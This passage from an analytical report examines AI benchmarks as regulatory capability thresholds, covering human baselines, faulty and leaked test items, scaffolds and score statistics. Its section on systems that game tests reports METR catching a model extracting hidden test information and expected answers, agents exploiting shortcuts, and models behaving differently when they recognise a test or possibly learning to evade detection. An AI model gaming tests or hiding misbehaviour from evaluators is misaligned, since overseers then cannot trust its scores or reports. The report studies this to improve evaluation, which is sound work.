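GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is still large on Martínez's curve for first-time takers, where GPT-3.5 scored at the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. Bommarito and Katz had found in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) that GPT-3.5 trailed human candidates by about 17 percent on multiple choice. GPT-4 also improved on GPT-3.5 in medicine. *Comparison of the Performance of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4* used three sittings of the German medical licensing examination and found that GPT-3.5 answered 58 percent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 85 percent, while the students averaged 76 percent.

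### Why a person's percentile does not transfer to a model

No More Marking's *What is the right way of assessing AI?* argues that a test score matters only because of what people can infer from it. If a candidate saw the paper the night before, even a high score no longer supports the usual inference. When the candidate is honest, examiners can infer many abilities they never tested. Someone who has finished law school and passed the bar can nearly always remember what a client told them last week, or notice that a document is missing and ask for it. The examination can leave out such abilities because people who pass usually have them, but a model can have the legal knowledge without them.

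OpenAI's own results hint that GPT-4's abilities are not correlated in the way people's are. The model scored at the 99th percentile on the verbal section of the GRE, an American test for postgraduate applicants, but only at about the 54th on the writing section, and between the 8th and 22nd on a school examination in English literature. It scored at or above the 99th percentile in a national biology competition but below the 5th in programming contests. Some of this unevenness is due to differences in who takes each test. GPT-4 scored at the 89th percentile on SAT mathematics but between the 6th and 12th on the AMC 10, a competition that attracts students who are already good at mathematics.

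Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, made the general case against such comparisons in *GPT-4 and professional benchmarks* (2023). They argued that a model's training text is so large that it contains questions close to almost anything an examiner might ask, even when the exact question has not leaked, so the model can succeed with shallower reasoning than a person needs. Bar questions also resemble one another much more than they resemble a lawyer's work, so training on old questions may raise a model's score without making it equally useful to lawyers. Professional exams also give too much weight to subject knowledge, which language models are best at, and too little to practical skills. Narayanan and Kapoor wanted researchers to study professionals using AI in their jobs instead. Martínez similarly describes the bar as a closed-book exam for people that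 GPT-4 could, in effect, take with the book open.

There is evidence against the strongest form of this argument, that a high score reflects little more than recall. OpenAI checked the bar questions and reported that they were not in GPT-4's training data, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that GPT-4 had probably not seen this test before, unlike most of the others. The two longer writing tasks are also hard to pass from memory, because they are set in an invented jurisdiction and candidates must use only the law in the file, even where it contradicts real law. Katz and his co-authors expected GPT-4 to rely on what it had learned in training, and were surprised that it largely did not. They gave it just over 4 out of 6 on both tasks, though they again did the grading themselves.

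One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's article gave GPT-4 a business-school question whose changed details had led GPT-3.5 to a wrong answer, and GPT-4 answered it correctly every time. The experiment was small, but later models have improved on GPT-4 across many kinds of test, which supports the reader. The weaker form of the argument still holds, which is that a model can reason well enough to pass an exam and still lack abilities that a passing score implies in a human.

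Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans*, are more optimistic about borrowing from human examinations. They recommend using psychometrics, the statistical theory behind such tests, to estimate the abilities underlying a model's scores. This is compatible with Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism as long as evaluators apply the methods to data on models and do not assume that conclusions about people also hold for models.

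### Does the examination predict lawyers' work?

Even for people, there is little evidence that bar exam scores predict later performance as a lawyer. Experts match the exam's questions to what new lawyers need to know, which is evidence that the exam covers the knowledge and skills the job requires (content validity), but not that higher scorers do the job better (predictive validity). Predictive validity is hard to study directly because people who fail cannot practise, so researchers can compare only lawyers who passed, and because there is no agreed way to score a lawyer's work.

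Martínez gives reasons to expect only a loose connection between bar scores and lawyers' performance. The examination tests general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and its multiple-choice questions do not resemble legal practice. Essay writing is closer to the job, and GPT-4 did worst on the essays. These are arguments rather than measurements, but they give an evaluator little basis for inferring a model's ability to do legal work from its bar score. Nobody has established a strong correlation between bar scores and performance for lawyers, and even if one existed, it would not automatically hold for a model.

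### What a human baseline has to state

A human baseline is the result that people achieve on the same test as the AI system. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also report the resources and conditions participants had, and any important differences between their test and the AI's. The bar claim would have met almost none of these requirements, because OpenAI named no reference group.

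Recent proposals disagree about whom to recruit. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Romero and Martínez-Plumed (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, consider most baselines too narrow and want to tie scores to the world population. To do this, they have to extrapolate from existing test data and use language models to fill the gaps, so their scale depends partly on the kind of system it is meant to measure.

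Other researchers want specialists. In *SciPredict* (2026), which tests predictions of scientific experiments, 74.4 percent of the participants had doctorates, and the researchers matched each person's expertise to the questions.

The comparison group for a capability threshold should depend on the feared harm. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a test of biological tasks relevant to biosecurity, compares models with qualified biologists, most of whom are presumably far more skilled than an amateur. That comparison helps an official judge whether a system can replace a specialist, but judging what an untrained person could do with the system's help requires a baseline of untrained people.

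The size of the human comparison group also matters. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), an industrial maintenance benchmark, tested nine working practitioners on 40 questions, and their scores ranged from 25 to 67.5 percent. Seven of 29 models beat the best practitioner, but none by a statistically significant margin. The researchers sensibly limited their claim to these nine practitioners. Each one accounts for about 11 percentile points, so a trigger at the 90th percentile would depend on a single person's score.

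How evaluators summarise the human results can also change the threshold. *TasteVal* (2026), which measures judgment in AI research, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as its baseline. If people are drawn at random from the same group, the better of two falls on average at about the 67th percentile of that group, and the best of ten at about the 91st. The expert baseline can therefore be much harder to beat on a task that more experts attempted. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)*, evaluators should justify using a summary of the human results that is neither the mean nor the measure used for the model.

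Participants also need a reason to try. *ABC-Bench* paid 200 dollars for each finished task, with a five-hour limit, and *TasteVal* paid experts to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before they began. *M3-BENCH* (2026), which tests behaviour in games of mixed cooperation and competition, paid 50 participants an hourly rate and lists the lack of a performance bonus as a limitation. People on an hourly rate earn the same however hard they try, and if they make little effort, a model can beat them without being especially capable.

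Tools and time may be the easiest conditions to overlook. In *AppSci-Bench* (2026), two people attempted each agent-building task, with a flexible limit of four hours and access to an AI coding assistant. Outperforming them is a demanding standard for an AI system, but the comparison does not measure unaided human ability. *ABC-Bench* banned AI use and checked compliance with screenshots. *TasteVal* gave its experts the same coding assistant, computing budget and time as the AI systems, but required them to design and interpret the experiments themselves because it was testing that ability.

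Evaluators should also report failed human attempts. *Think Fast* (2026), which compares models with the time people need for a task, estimates human times using only the 495 successful attempts out of 733. That is reasonable for measuring how long a correct solution takes, but if slower people tend to give up, the estimates will understate how long hard tasks take a typical participant.

Developers have been slow to report such details. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three frontier model reports from spring 2025 with this standard and found noticeable gaps, particularly in example questions and in descriptions of how testers had tried to get the best performance from a model.

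### Current models

GPT-4's 45th percentile does not indicate how the far more capable systems of 2026 would perform. Nobody seems to have given a current model a whole bar examination with trained graders marking blind and a stated reference group, so there is no sound percentile to replace it. Such a test would also need new norms, because the new bar examination reports scores on a different scale.

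Developers have turned to harder questions that have no population of human test takers for comparison. *FrontierScience* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model that newer ones have overtaken, reached 77.1 percent on olympiad-style science problems and 25 percent on research problems when it could generate more text before answering. The researchers did not collect a human baseline, and without one neither score can be converted to a percentile. The questions are so specialised that a fair baseline might require recruiting experts in each narrow field.

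## Audits of benchmarks: leaked items, gaming, faulty scoring and saturation

Harder questions are of little use for setting a capability threshold if some have incorrect answer keys, others have leaked, and the best systems will soon answer nearly all of them. In 2026, auditors found serious faults in several of the benchmarks AI developers cite most often. Some faults raise scores and others lower them, so a regulator cannot correct for them by assuming every score is slightly too high.

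### Tests that reject correct answers

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. For each task, a model receives the unfixed code and a description of the fault, and must write a change that passes every hidden test. OpenAI released this version in 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 candidate tasks and removed those with unfair tests or vague instructions.

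Progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed by early 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9 to 80.9 percent in six months. To find out whether the models or the tasks were responsible for the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six engineers review each of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 59.4 percent of these tasks had serious faults. In 35.5 percent, the tests accepted only one way of writing the solution. One test required a function with a specific name that the instructions never mentioned. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for things the task description left out. In one case, the original programmer had fixed three problems at once, but the description covered only one.

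The audit covered 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, all of which models often failed, and found faults in 82 of them, or 59.4 percent. Those 82 are 16.4 percent of the whole benchmark, but its overall fault rate is unknown because the audit did not cover the other 362 tasks. If no legitimate solution could pass the 82 faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6 percent, less than three points above the record at the time.

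Scoring faults of this kind can disable a trigger. Suppose that 12 percent of a benchmark's items reject correct answers. A system that answers every item correctly then scores 88 percent, too low to set off a trigger at 90 percent. A system that has memorised the expected answers can still pass the faulty items, so the trigger would fire only for systems with memorised answers, whose scores are the least reliable evidence of capability.

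OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew the advice in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated each flagged task, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4 percent of all public tasks). Human engineers, working five to a task, found 249 broken tasks (34.1 percent). OpenAI estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks are broken.

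Some of the broken tasks were too easy because their tests left out so much of the requested feature that an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers put 9.4 percent of the benchmark in this group, and the agents put 4.1 percent. The top score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. If 27.4 percent of tasks are broken, a system that solved all the sound tasks and no others would score 72.6 percent, so at least 7.7 points of the top score must have come from broken tasks, through lax tests, lucky guesses or memorized solutions.

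Even a mathematics benchmark can contain many faulty problems, although mathematics ought to be easier to grade because a program can check a final answer against the right one. FrontierMath is a set of very hard problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Tiers 1 to 3 range from advanced undergraduate work to early doctoral research, and Tier 4 consists of research-level problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The total rose after mathematicians checked the flags by hand, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records errors in 42 percent of problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 of the 350 problems and removed 12. In Tier 4, 19 of the 50 problems were faulty. By then researchers had been quoting FrontierMath scores for 19 months.

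Older tests have similar faults, though their extent is less clear. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives rates of invalid questions for nine benchmarks, from 2 percent on the mathematics part of MMLU to 42 percent on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The rates across whole benchmarks are probably much lower, because experts reviewed questions that researchers had selected as suspicious from patterns in models' answers. The chart's axis is labelled "Precision@50", which normally means the share of the 50 most suspicious questions that turned out to be faulty.

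### Leaked items

SWE-bench Verified also has a contamination problem, because its tasks come from public code that many AI developers use to train their models. OpenAI became suspicious when its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one task, the hidden tests required a setting that the instructions did not clearly specify. The model's written reasoning referred to both the setting and the later software version that introduced it.

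OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about every task, for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, each of the three could reproduce the original human fix or details of the task description word for word.

OpenAI concluded that gains on the benchmark no longer reflect meaningful gains in real software development. Its experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that each model had been trained on some of the tasks. The experiment does not measure how many points this added to the models' scores, and a model can improve at programming while also memorizing more answers.

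How much leaked items inflate a score depends on how many have leaked. Suppose that 20 percent of a benchmark's items are in a system's training data, and that the system always gets those right but solves only 60 percent of items it has never seen. Its score is 0.20 × 100 + 0.80 × 60 = 68 percent. The system would cross a threshold set at 65 percent, even though its success rate on unseen items is 60 percent.

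Errors from leaks and faulty tests can also offset each other. If 12 percent of the unseen items reject correct answers, the same system passes only 52.8 percent of them, and its total score falls to about 62 percent. That is close to its true rate of 60 percent only because two large errors nearly cancel. An auditor who fixed the faulty tests but not the leaks would make the score less accurate.

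Evaluators can check for leaks by comparing a model's results on items its developer has seen with its results on items withheld from the developer. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has the solutions to many of the problems, while Epoch AI holds back the rest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 52 percent of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 whose solutions OpenAI had, and 42 percent of the others. In Tier 4, it solved 25 percent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had, and 55 percent of the others. Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant.

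These results show no clear sign that OpenAI trained on the solutions, but they don't rule it out. Epoch AI had withheld the solutions to only 53 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, so the 10-point difference there has a standard error of about 7.5 points. A leak that raised the score on those tiers by 10 points could easily go undetected.

### Choosing which result to publish

A developer can also improve its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Arena is a website where people vote on models' answers, and it turns the votes into chess-style ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) argued that developers could test or swap versions of a model there without the results appearing in the public record. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the study, some developers also had access to more of Arena's data than others, and the extra data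 improved results on tests derived from Arena. A high Arena rating may therefore partly reflect tuning to its voters' preferences.

Selecting the highest-rated of several versions can noticeably inflate a model's rating. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points above the true one. In March 2026 fewer than 25 points separated the top four developers on Arena, so a gain of that size could easily change their order. In 2025 critics accused Meta of using specially tuned versions of its Llama 4 model to climb the rankings, and of possibly training on test data. Meta disputed both claims.

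Published scores can also change after a launch. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, a Fortune reporter compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, and found that five figures had changed. The FrontierMath score for a rival, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8 percent to 78 and then to 83. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the version of the model, the scaffold and the run. Not every edit favoured OpenAI. Still, an engineer or regulator who read the page on different days could not have known which figure was right. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, a company that supplies training data, suggested that developers should have to explain what changed when they revise a figure.

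### Systems that game the test

Besides developers, AI systems themselves can distort a score by finding shortcuts during the test. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled humans' working time, that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its programming tasks, it detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests in one task and extracted source code that detailed the expected answer in another.

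METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depends almost entirely on how it scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | more than 270 hours | not stated |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. This can underestimate a model that took a shortcut but could have done the work properly. Discarding cheating attempts avoids that problem, but it left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting cheating attempts as successes gives the model credit for work it did not do. METR does not regard any of the three resulting figures as a robust measurement.

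If a law had set a trigger at 48 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have crossed it under two of these rules but not under METR's usual one. METR instead used other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

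A system can also gain from a shortcut without breaking any rule. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the term "protocol validity" for the requirement that an agent need the intended ability to succeed. They divide a failure into three steps, in which the test exposes a shortcut, the agent uses it, and the score misleads people about what the agent can do. They measure the shortcut's effect on the score as G = S_exploit − S_intended, the score with the shortcut minus the score on the same task without it.

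In one of their examples, the task is to design an efficient sorting procedure, and the best known design is already public. The agent reproduced that design and received full marks, and the record of its run contains no sign of an independent search. Looking up a known answer would be sensible at work, and is a problem here only because evaluators want to know whether the agent can discover something new.

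Shao and colleagues used a language model to examine records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks, and checked its findings against each agent's actions, its submission and the grader's scoring. They found evidence that a shortcut existed and was used in 67.0 percent of runs on FrontierScience, the set of olympiad and research problems on which GPT-5.2 was tested, and in 66.7 percent of tasks on another benchmark, AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. Those comparisons cover only some of the cases, so the range is not an estimate of how inflated agent benchmark scores are in general.

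Their method does not count a score as misleading if the agent ignored an available shortcut or gained nothing from it. But for a long-lived trigger, even an unused shortcut matters, because a later and more capable agent may find it. Scores would then jump without any matching gain in the ability the regulator cares about.

### One model with two scaffolds

GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark show how much the scaffold can matter. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested Astra with two scaffolds. The Standard scaffold is the same for every company's model and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses features OpenAI designed for its own model, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense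 long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists the scores at each setting for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning setting | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored 34 points higher using the adapter with reasoning set to "none" than using the Standard scaffold at full effort. Better memory made a far bigger difference than more reasoning. It also saved money. The run that scored 99.9 percent cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7 percent cost about $26,000.

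Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 percent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent. TNW corrected its own coverage, noting that Sol's score came from the Standard scaffold. The fair comparison is therefore Astra's 62.7 percent against Sol's 7.8 percent, which is still a large improvement.

ARC Prize prefers the Standard scaffold for comparing companies because it tests every model under the same conditions. A regulator concerned with danger has more reason to look at the higher score, since any developer who pays for access to Astra can use the features behind it. Better scaffolds may soon raise scores further. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5, which had scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, completed every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. A model can therefore be well below a trigger at release and cross it later because another company wrote better software around it.

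Astra's near-perfect score is also weak evidence about autonomy. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is a general intelligence, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most situations outside a test.

### Scores that are too low

For a safety threshold, underestimating a system's capability is usually more dangerous than overestimating it, because the system can then be released without the safeguards it needs. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collected examples from reports by testing bodies and from their own reading of agents' logs, which are step-by-step records of what an agent saw, did and submitted. In some evaluations, errors in using tools accounted for half or more of the failed tasks, and adding a missing tool often improved performance by over 10 percent. Most benchmarks also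 count a refusal as a failure, even when the model could have done the task.

Small token budgets have a similar effect. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and evaluators usually cap the number to control costs. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that the performance of cybersecurity agents rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so each tenfold increase adds a similar amount. If that amount were 10 percentage points, an evaluator who stopped at one million tokens would report a score 20 points lower than an attacker could get with 100 million. Epoch AI limits models to one million tokens per FrontierMath problem and requires an answer once a model has used 660,000.

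Access to tools matters even on a mathematics test. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* combined results from many runs of several models and found that ChatGPT Agent had solved 14 problems that no other system had. It was the only one with a web search tool, which Epoch AI thinks is the likely reason. An evaluator who tested only the models without search would have thought that AI could not solve those problems.

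Grading errors can also lower scores. A bug in one set of programming tasks led METR to underestimate Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16 percent, and overly strict marking on a test of reproducing scientific results led to a 17 percent underestimate for Claude Opus 4.5. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, in which agents deal with simulated airline customers. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led evaluators to underestimate by nearly 50 percent how often an agent completed the same task in all five of its attempts. This measure is especially vulnerable to bad tasks because a single unfair rejection turns a success into a failure.

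Some systems also behave differently when they recognise a test, so a low score does not always mean a lack of ability.

### How long a hard test lasts

Even a benchmark with perfect items and scoring loses its value as models approach the maximum score. Suppose a new model triples the odds of a correct answer on each problem. If the old model had even odds, the expected score rises from 50 to 75 percent, or about ten more correct answers on a test of 41 problems. If the old model already got 40 of the 41 right, the same improvement raises the expected score from 97.6 to 99.2 percent, which is less than one extra problem. The test can no longer detect an improvement that would be obvious at lower scores. Any faulty items also make up a growing share of the remaining failures, so a plateau near the top may reflect faults in the test more than the limits of the models.

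FrontierMath Tier 4 went from launch to saturation in about 14 months. Epoch AI created it in July 2025, after reasoning models had begun to make progress on the first three tiers. At first the best score was about 5 percent, and all models together had solved three of the 50 problems. Epoch AI suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported a record of 13 percent for GPT-5 Pro, and GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38 percent. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88 percent on the corrected version of the benchmark, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent in September and solved the one problem that no AI system had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to henry's (2026) *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6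 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, written for the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

The correction makes it hard to say how fast the models improved, because part of the rise from 38 to 88 percent may come from removing or repairing faulty problems, but it does not change the overall picture. By one measure, ARC-AGI-3 saturated even faster. ARC Prize's paper reported a score of about 0.5 percent for the best frontier model at the benchmark's release in March 2026, and Astra reached 99.9 percent with the Provider Adapter in September. The benchmark can still distinguish between the leading models when they use the Standard scaffold.

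Legislation is much slower. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. If a legislature had started work on a Tier 4 trigger when the test appeared and moved at the same speed, the law would take effect in late 2028, about two years after saturation. A trigger at 50 percent would have looked demanding in July 2025, but by 2028 it would be as outdated as the MMLU thresholds.

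The law would also have to specify a version of the test. Legislators who copied Tier 4 into a bill in 2025 would have included 19 faulty problems. If they let Epoch AI correct the problems, a private institute that receives funding from OpenAI could change the law's effect. Otherwise, developers would have to meet a standard that its creators had abandoned.

### Private items, logs and repeated audits

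Keeping test items private is the most direct protection against leaks. OpenAI now wants specialists to write items specifically for benchmarks and trained reviewers to mark the answers, although it acknowledges that this is expensive. Stanford HAI describes a proposal for something closer to a supervised exam, with secure conditions, regularly replaced items and a delay before results are published. Replacing items makes scores harder to compare, because 60 percent on this year's questions may not mean the same as 60 percent on last year's. Someone has to match the difficulty of the two sets before a fixed threshold can apply to both.

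Keeping test items private also makes faults harder to find. Outside mathematicians could not check most of FrontierMath, which may be one reason its errors lasted so long. Anyone could inspect the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but any developer could also train on them. A regulator can reduce the tradeoff between secrecy and scrutiny by giving private items to several independent reviewers, though each additional reviewer increases the risk of a leak.

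Another way to prevent leaked answers is to use problems that nobody has solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, describes a benchmark of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős that were still open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. Requiring a proof also prevents a system from passing with a correct answer it can't justify, which is possible on tests that check only the final answer. Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved, said that earlier AI systems had looked for numerical shortcuts, while Astra's solution was close to his own.

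Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3 percent, so this test is far from saturated, but it is still a poor basis for a trigger. Nobody knows how hard an open problem is until someone solves it, so nobody can say in advance what a score of 10 percent would imply. Lean can confirm that a proof matches the formal version of a problem, but people still have to check that the formal version matches the original. Once a solution becomes public, the problem can leak like any other.

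Reading agents' logs can reveal shortcuts and unfair failures that a final score hides. Kirgis and colleagues argue that better test design cannot replace log reading, because designers will never anticipate every shortcut. But a single run can involve thousands of steps, so evaluators increasingly rely on language models to read the logs, and these models also make mistakes. Evaluators may also lack access to a model's reasoning, the most useful part of the record. OpenAI gave METR access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, whereas the adapter that produced Astra's best ARC-AGI-3 score preserves reasoning that ARC Prize cannot see. METR adds that it might become more worried if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they could have learned to avoid detection.

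Benchmarks need repeated audits because a change to the tasks, agent, scaffold or scoring can introduce new shortcuts or faults. Shao and colleagues recommend repeating the check after every such change, which takes a lot of work. The engineers who selected the tasks for SWE-bench Verified carried out more than 5,000 reviews, three for each candidate task, and still let many faulty tasks through. AI systems now make audits cheaper, and both OpenAI and Epoch AI used them to find suspicious items for people to examine. Any law that names a benchmark would need to fund audits for as long as the threshold remains in force. It would also need to settle whether a developer that crossed the threshold on a faulty version must still meet the resulting obligations after the benchmark is corrected.

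## Statistics across models: what scores share and what they predict

An audit examines one benchmark at a time, but developers and research institutes publish scores on dozens. Combining the scores should limit the effect of a leaked item or a bad marking rule in any one test, and a regulator could then set a trigger on the combined figure. Whether that would be an improvement depends on what the scores have in common and whether the common part predicts anything outside the tests.

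### Many tests on one scale

A plain average does not work, because different models have taken different tests. A weak model with scores only on easy benchmarks would have a higher average than a strong one with scores only on FrontierMath. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes, gets around this with a method from human examinations called item-response theory. It estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, with funding from Google DeepMind. Their formula is

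score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

C_m is the capability of model m, D_b is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α_b controls how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50 percent. Ho and his co-authors apply the formula to whole benchmarks, whereas item-response theory usually uses it to give the chance that one person answers one question correctly.

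GPT-4 has an estimated capability of 1.60, and GPT-5 has 2.65. For a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 3, the formula predicts scores of about 23 percent for GPT-4 and 88 percent for GPT-5.

A computer finds these numbers by searching for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the recorded scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, and left out any model with three or fewer scores. Models with scores on both an old test and a new one link the two tests to the same scale, so researchers can compare an early model with a recent one even if the two have no test in common.

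The zero point is arbitrary. The researchers set it at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, so a capability of 2.65 means nothing by itself. They suggest reading differences between models as fractions of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. OpenAI's o1-mini, for example, is better than GPT-4 by about half that gap. A model's figure can also change slightly each time Epoch AI adds data and refits the formula, so here too a law would have to specify which edition of the scores it uses.

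### What a high correlation shows

A single number per model accounts for more of the variation in benchmark scores than one might expect. The fitted formula's R², the share of variation it accounts for, averages 81 percent on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71 percent on those with more than 25.

Ho and colleagues also tested whether their capability estimates predict METR's time horizons, which they had not used to build the scale. They fitted a line to about 60 percent of the models and tested it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for individual benchmarks. Only 18 of the 38 benchmarks shared enough models with METR's data for this comparison, and some of those results are uncertain. FrontierMath, for example, reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. SWE-bench Verified predicted the horizons less accurately than guessing the average would,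 which is surprising for a programming test because most of METR's tasks also involve software.

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, and a combined score usually predicts a further test better than a single score does. But Claude models scored higher than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which uses images, while Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that companies optimise for different things. Such exceptions matter for a threshold on one dangerous ability, because a model that a company had trained hard for that ability could have an unremarkable combined score.

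Some of the correlation between scores arises because newer models have mostly had more training, which raises nearly all their scores together. Similarly, shoe size and reading ability correlate strongly across a primary school because older children have bigger feet and read better, but the correlation almost disappears within one class. Scores are therefore likely to be less correlated among models released in the same month, which matters to a regulator who has to choose between two of them.

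A correlation between two tests is weak evidence about how either relates to a third quantity that nobody has measured. Suppose that tests A and B correlate at 0.8, and that B correlates at 0.6 with success in unsupervised work. The correlation between A and success in unsupervised work must then lie within 0.8 × 0.6 ± √((1 − 0.8²)(1 − 0.6²)), or between 0 and 0.96. If nobody has measured success in unsupervised work, even that wide range cannot be calculated. Adding more benchmarks to the index makes its estimate of the common factor more precise, but does not show how that factor relates to an outcome missing from the data.

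### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon comes closer to measuring real-world autonomy, because its tasks require a system to act and its unit is human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced it with 170 tasks. Sixty-six are single steps that take a software developer 30 seconds or less, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Most of the others take between a minute and 30 hours. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, with a thirtyfold improvement as the goal.

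METR timed skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, as they attempted the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, so attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. METR then ran each AI system about eight times on each task and fitted a curve for each system:

p(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t)).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and the fit finds the values of h and β. When t equals h, the predicted chance of success is 50 percent, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. The Epoch index uses a similar formula, but with a difficulty estimated from the AI results in place of human time.

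The time horizon measures tasks by how long they take a person, so a system with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in ten minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and compares the human baseline to a new hire or a freelance contractor, whereas most real work draws on earlier conversations and familiarity with existing code. Kwa and colleagues measured the effect of that familiarity on a small set of fixes to METR's own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code, and the AI systems did about as well as expected from the contractors' times. The same systems would have a far shorter horizon if it were based on the maintainers' times.

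### From 50 percent to 99 percent

A 50 percent success rate is a low standard for work that nobody checks. METR also reports the horizon at 80 percent success, and for the models in the 2025 paper it was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its horizon on METR's original suite was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 percent and 27 minutes at 80 percent.

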